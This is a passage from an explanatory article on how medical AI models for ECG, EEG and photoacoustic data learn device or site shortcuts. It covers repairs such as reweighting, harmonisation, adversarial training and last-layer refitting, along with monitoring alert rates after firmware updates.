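Recording some people on two devices is also useful. The disease is the same in both recordings, so if the model's diagnosis changes, the cause must be the device or something else that changed between the recordings. Staff should vary which device comes first. They should also record some people twice on the same device to measure how often the diagnosis changes when the device doesn't. If the diagnosis changes for 10 of 100 people, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

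All this slows recruitment. Site 5 has the best design but contributed only 60 people. For a rare disease, developers may have to settle for a comparison group from the same clinic and the same months.

### Balancing and reweighting

Developers who can't collect new data can change how much each existing recording counts. In the earlier example with two devices, device A recorded 400 healthy and 100 ill people, and device B recorded 150 healthy and 350 ill. Developers could balance these data by undersampling, keeping 100 healthy and 100 ill people from A and 150 of each from B. Illness would then be equally common on both devices, but they would lose half of the recordings.

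Reweighting keeps every recording but changes how much each one counts, to break the link between device and illness. Each ill person recorded on device A counts 2.25 times and each healthy person on device B counts 1.83 times, while people in the two larger groups (healthy on A and ill on B) count about two thirds as much as before. The weighted data give about as much precision as 744 equally weighted recordings, compared with 500 after undersampling.

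In the photoacoustic study, researchers tested undersampling on images of 295 people taken with two devices of the same model. About half of the people had narrowed leg arteries. When device and disease were correlated at 0.5 in the training data, about as strongly as in the example, the AUROC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the link in the test data. A network trained on balanced data stayed stable. Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which in groups of equal size means 62.5% of people imaged on one device are ill and 37.5% on the other. The researchers warn that undersampling can make predictions noisier when data are scarce.

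ECG evidence supports the same conclusion. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found no bias when the outcome was equally common in all their cohorts, so balancing the outcome rates worked even though they never learned how a network could tell the cohorts apart.

Balancing only breaks the links between illness and the variables that developers balance. If they balance by device, the model can still use the recording date or the ward. They also cannot balance by device if one device recorded only ill people.

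### Adding the artifact at random

If developers know the cue and can imitate it, they can add it to training recordings regardless of diagnosis. Mains hum, for example, then appears in recordings from both ill and healthy people.

Adding the artifact to a random half of the recordings may not break its link with the diagnosis. Varam and colleagues sabotaged networks by planting an artifact in 98% of the ECGs with a heart attack and 2% of the others. If a developer adds it to a random half of all these ECGs, and adding it twice looks the same as adding it once, 99% of the heart attack ECGs and 51% of the others will have it. The odds ratio falls from about 2,400 to 95, but the link is still very strong. An ECG without the artifact would almost certainly come from someone without a heart attack. To break the link, the developer has to add the artifact to about 98% of the ECGs that have neither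 a heart attack nor the artifact, or remove it from the ECGs that already have it before adding it at random.

Adding random artifacts during training can work well. Varam and colleagues' best ordinary repairs, which included further training of this kind, raised the AUROC for heart attacks from below 0.70 to above 0.83. The winning Chagas team also added artificial hum during training, though its separate effect is unknown. Training with random artifacts doesn't protect against a cue that the developers haven't thought of.

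### Harmonising filters and sampling rates

Harmonising means giving all recordings the same sampling rate, length, filters and scale. It takes little effort and removes the most obvious differences, but usually leaves others.

The photoacoustic researchers applied five corrections for faulty sensors, noise and image depth. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, and the two devices' images looked much more alike, but a network could still tell the devices apart with an AUROC of 1.0. In the Chagas competition, cutting all ECGs to the same length also did little to improve the model that Singstad and colleagues trained only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL.

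Developers can't harmonise a difference they don't know about, which was the problem with the Danish and British ECGs. After harmonising, they should retrain the origin classifier to see how accurately it can still identify where each recording came from.

Harmonising can also remove signs of disease. Razmara and colleagues explain that a notch filter against mains hum may remove genuine brain activity at the same frequency. A filter against slow drift does little harm to brain responses if its cutoff is 0.1 Hz, but a cutoff of 0.3 to 0.5 Hz can noticeably shift their timing. Some sharp epileptic discharges contain frequencies above 70 Hz, so a filter that removes everything above 30 Hz can smear them.

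A common format discards more information as the number of sources grows, because it can include only what every source provides. Of the three ECG collections in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, one was provided at a sampling rate of 100 Hz and another has only two leads. A format common to all three would therefore lose everything above 50 Hz and at least ten of the 12 leads.

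### Adversarial training against the source

In adversarial training, a second network tries to identify the source of each recording from the diagnostic model's internal representation. The diagnostic model learns to diagnose correctly and to make the second network fail:

loss = diagnosis error − λ × source error.

λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the source. If λ is too low, the cue remains, and if it is too high, training removes signs of disease along with the cue.

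The second danger is greatest when source and diagnosis nearly coincide, because removing all information about the source then removes information about the diagnosis too. Similarly, *Boundary-aware Prototype-driven Adversarial Alignment for Cross-Corpus EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) warns that if the classes differ between two EEG datasets, forcing the datasets to look alike can match people of one class with people of another and distort the boundary between the classes.

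Wong and colleagues therefore used one source classifier for healthy people and another for people with depression. They tested the model at site 1, which had supplied no data for training on the diagnosis:

| Version of the model | Balanced accuracy at the training sites | Balanced accuracy at site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.832 | 0.645 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.728 | 0.529 |
| Without matching across sites | 0.847 | 0.604 |

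Another part of the method, matching across sites, pulls together the representations of people who have the same diagnosis but come from different sites. It lowered accuracy slightly at the training sites and raised it somewhat at the new one, as one would expect when a model stops using a shortcut. Adversarial training raised accuracy at both the training sites and the new one, so it probably did more than remove a shortcut. It may also have made training more stable.

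The improvement at site 1 is encouraging but hard to interpret, because patients and healthy people were recorded there in separate periods. Site 5 is the fairer test, and the full model reached 0.563 there with eyes open and 0.671 with eyes closed. With only 60 people, each figure is uncertain by about 0.12, so the eyes-open result is compatible with guessing.

Separate classifiers push the model to represent the healthy people at sites 0 and 2 similarly, and the patients at sites 3, 4 and 6 similarly, but they never directly penalise a difference between those two groups of sites. Almost all the evidence against using that difference as a cue comes from the 60 people at site 5, or from those at site 1 when site 5 is the test site. Two Chagas teams had a similar difficulty with adversarial training.

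High scores for this method need scrutiny. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review, lists an adversarial model with over 98% accuracy on two EEG datasets for dementia, but notes that the researchers didn't report how they controlled leakage. They also trained the model on unlabelled recordings from the dataset they tested it on. The test therefore resembles use at a hospital that supplies recordings in advance, not at one that simply starts using the model.

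### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a network combines its internal features into a diagnosis. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) explains that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the real signs of the disease as well, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers can therefore keep the rest of the network and refit this layer on a small dataset in which every combination of device and diagnosis is equally common. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), this worked significantly better when the network had not seen the refitting data in training.

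In the EEG audit by Mussabayeva and colleagues, fitting the last layer with weights that broke the link between reference and diagnosis cut the share of diagnoses that changed with the reference from 44.5% to 13.8%. This fitting also removes the advantage that the shortcut gives while the link holds.

Refitting the last layer can't help if the network never learned the signs of the disease, and the new layer may still use the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-served group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

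Other repairs act on the inner layers. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), researchers added noise to the first second of one lead in PTB-XL ECGs with hypertrophy of the left lower chamber. They trained a network on these data, then tested it on ECGs with the noise added to every diagnosis:

| Repair | Overall accuracy | False positives for hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 43% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the noisy part of the trace | 95% | 32% |
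| Penalise sensitivity to the noise in an inner layer | 96% | 9% |
| Remove the noise direction from an inner layer | 96% | 2% |

Without the noise, every version was 96% accurate and had a false positive rate for hypertrophy that rounded to 0%, so testing on clean recordings would not have revealed the fault. On noisy recordings, the fault lowered overall accuracy by only two points, even though the network wrongly diagnosed hypertrophy in 43% of the people without it. After a repair, developers should check sensitivity as well as false positives, because a network could have few false positives simply by hardly ever diagnosing hypertrophy.

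The researchers also found that the share of the heat map falling on the noise rose from 48% to 57% after the first repair, even though false positives fell. Developers should judge a repair by the model's decisions rather than its heat maps.

Removing a direction can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The same method lowered one network's accuracy on clean photographs of skin lesions from 85% to 42%. Applying the removal only to images that seemed to contain the artifact kept accuracy at 84%. For one of the ECG encoders in PhysioTRACE, the removal failed the audit because it lowered accuracy too much.

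### Restricting or withdrawing the model

If a repair fails or will take months, a hospital can limit the model to the conditions in which it works. Limiting it to one type of device often works against a device cue, because the cue can't make the model rank one patient as more ill than another when they all have the same device.

The device still affects the threshold. In the two-device example, device B alone raised the odds of illness about ninefold, so a hospital that uses only device B may get far too many alerts until it sets a new threshold from its own patients. The restriction to one device also ends in practice when a machine gets new firmware, because the hospital then has two kinds of device again.

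A ban on using a model with unfamiliar brands of ECG machine may be stricter than necessary. In *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning*, van de Leur, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) trained a network mostly on ECGs from General Electric machines and report that it also did very well at a hospital with Mortara machines. They conclude that the device has very limited influence.

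Their results support that conclusion only weakly. The network had an AUROC of 0.77 in the 248 patients from the two outside hospitals, compared with 0.73 for a model that used only age and sex. The network also received age and sex, which don't depend on the ECG machine, so it could have lost most of what it had learned from the waveform and still scored nearly as well. A hospital that wants to allow a new brand of machine should compare the model with an age-and-sex baseline on ECGs from that brand.

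Some restrictions apply to certain patients rather than certain devices. For example, anaesthetists could avoid relying on the bispectral index in patients who have received a muscle relaxant, but many surgical patients receive one, so this would rule out much of the monitor's use.

Withdrawing a model is the right choice if it fails in the patients who need it most, or if nobody can tell where it works. How much patients lose from the withdrawal depends on the alternative. A hospital that stops using the Hypotension Prediction Index can set an ordinary alarm at a mean arterial pressure of about 72 mmHg, and its patients lose little. Withdrawing a model that finds weak hearts doctors would otherwise miss could do more harm than restricting its use.

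### Monitoring alerts by device and site

A model that passed every test can fail later because the equipment changes. The hospital should log the date, site, device, firmware, filter settings and model version with each output. Hospital records already contain some of this information, such as the metadata Nyström and colleagues gathered on their ECG machines. The log should include the model's numerical output as well as the alert, because the numbers can drift before many of them cross the alert threshold.

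Suppose 20 hospitals use a model to find weak hearts. Each records 1,000 ECGs a month, 50 of them from people with a weak heart. A firmware update at one hospital then changes a filter, and its alert rate doubles:

| | One hospital, before | Same hospital, after | All 20, before | All 20, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 45 | 800 | 805 |
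| Weak hearts missed | 10 | 5 | 200 | 195 |
| Alerts that are correct | 40% | 22.5% | 40% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% | 92.6% |

Overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, and the total number of alerts rises by 5%, which a busy season could explain. At the updated hospital, the monthly number of alerts would normally vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a count of 200 is clearly not chance. Even in the first week, staff would see about 50 alerts instead of 25.

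Another advantage of alert rates is that the hospitals can calculate them without diagnoses. To calculate accuracy, they have to wait for ultrasound scans, which many patients without an alert never have.

A fall in alerts can be more dangerous than a rise. Suppose the update had instead halved the alerts to 50, of which 25 were correct. The hospital would miss 25 patients with weak hearts instead of 10, but the model's accuracy would rise from 93% to 95% because it would raise far fewer false alarms. Anyone who watched accuracy alone would think the model had improved.

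When the alert rate changes after a firmware update, the cause may be the update or a change in patients, for example because the hospital opened a heart failure clinic that month. The hospital can check by updating half of its machines first and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. If both halves serve similar patients, a difference in alert rates points to the update. Smartwatch makers can do the same by sending new firmware to a random group of users first.

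### Rechecking labels and reliance

The alert rate can also stay the same while the alerts go to the wrong people. To detect this, doctors need to recheck the diagnosis in a sample of patients, without seeing the model's output.

The sample should include people without an alert, but choosing them purely at random finds few missed cases. Before the update in the example, 10 of the 900 people without an alert had a weak heart, so a random sample of 200 from this group would include only about two of them. Hospitals can find more missed cases by sampling heavily from people just below the threshold, but they need to correct for this when they estimate the total number missed.

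After any change to hardware, filters or the recording protocol, developers should rerun the reliance test. A simple way to do this is to keep a few hundred unfiltered recordings, process them with the old and new settings, and compare the outputs. Some diagnoses will change even in a sound model, as they did in the EEG audit. Changes that mostly go in one direction, or a fall in AUROC, are more worrying.

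The result also shows which repair to try. If the new filter raises every output without changing the ranking, a new threshold for that firmware will solve the problem. If the ranking has changed too, a new threshold would return the alert rate to normal but hide the fault.

Devices can drift without an update. The photoacoustic study found different faults in two devices of the same model. One had several broken sensors, and in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers also measured three devices in a water tank, where differences between patients couldn't affect the result. Hospitals can run a similar check by connecting an ECG machine to a simulator that produces a known heartbeat and comparing the exported file with the previous month's.

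Drift can create new shortcuts when developers retrain the model on recent recordings. If the cardiology ward received new firmware first, the firmware will be correlated with heart disease in the training data, and the retrained model can learn to use it to predict disease. Developers therefore need to tabulate diagnosis against device and firmware again before they retrain.
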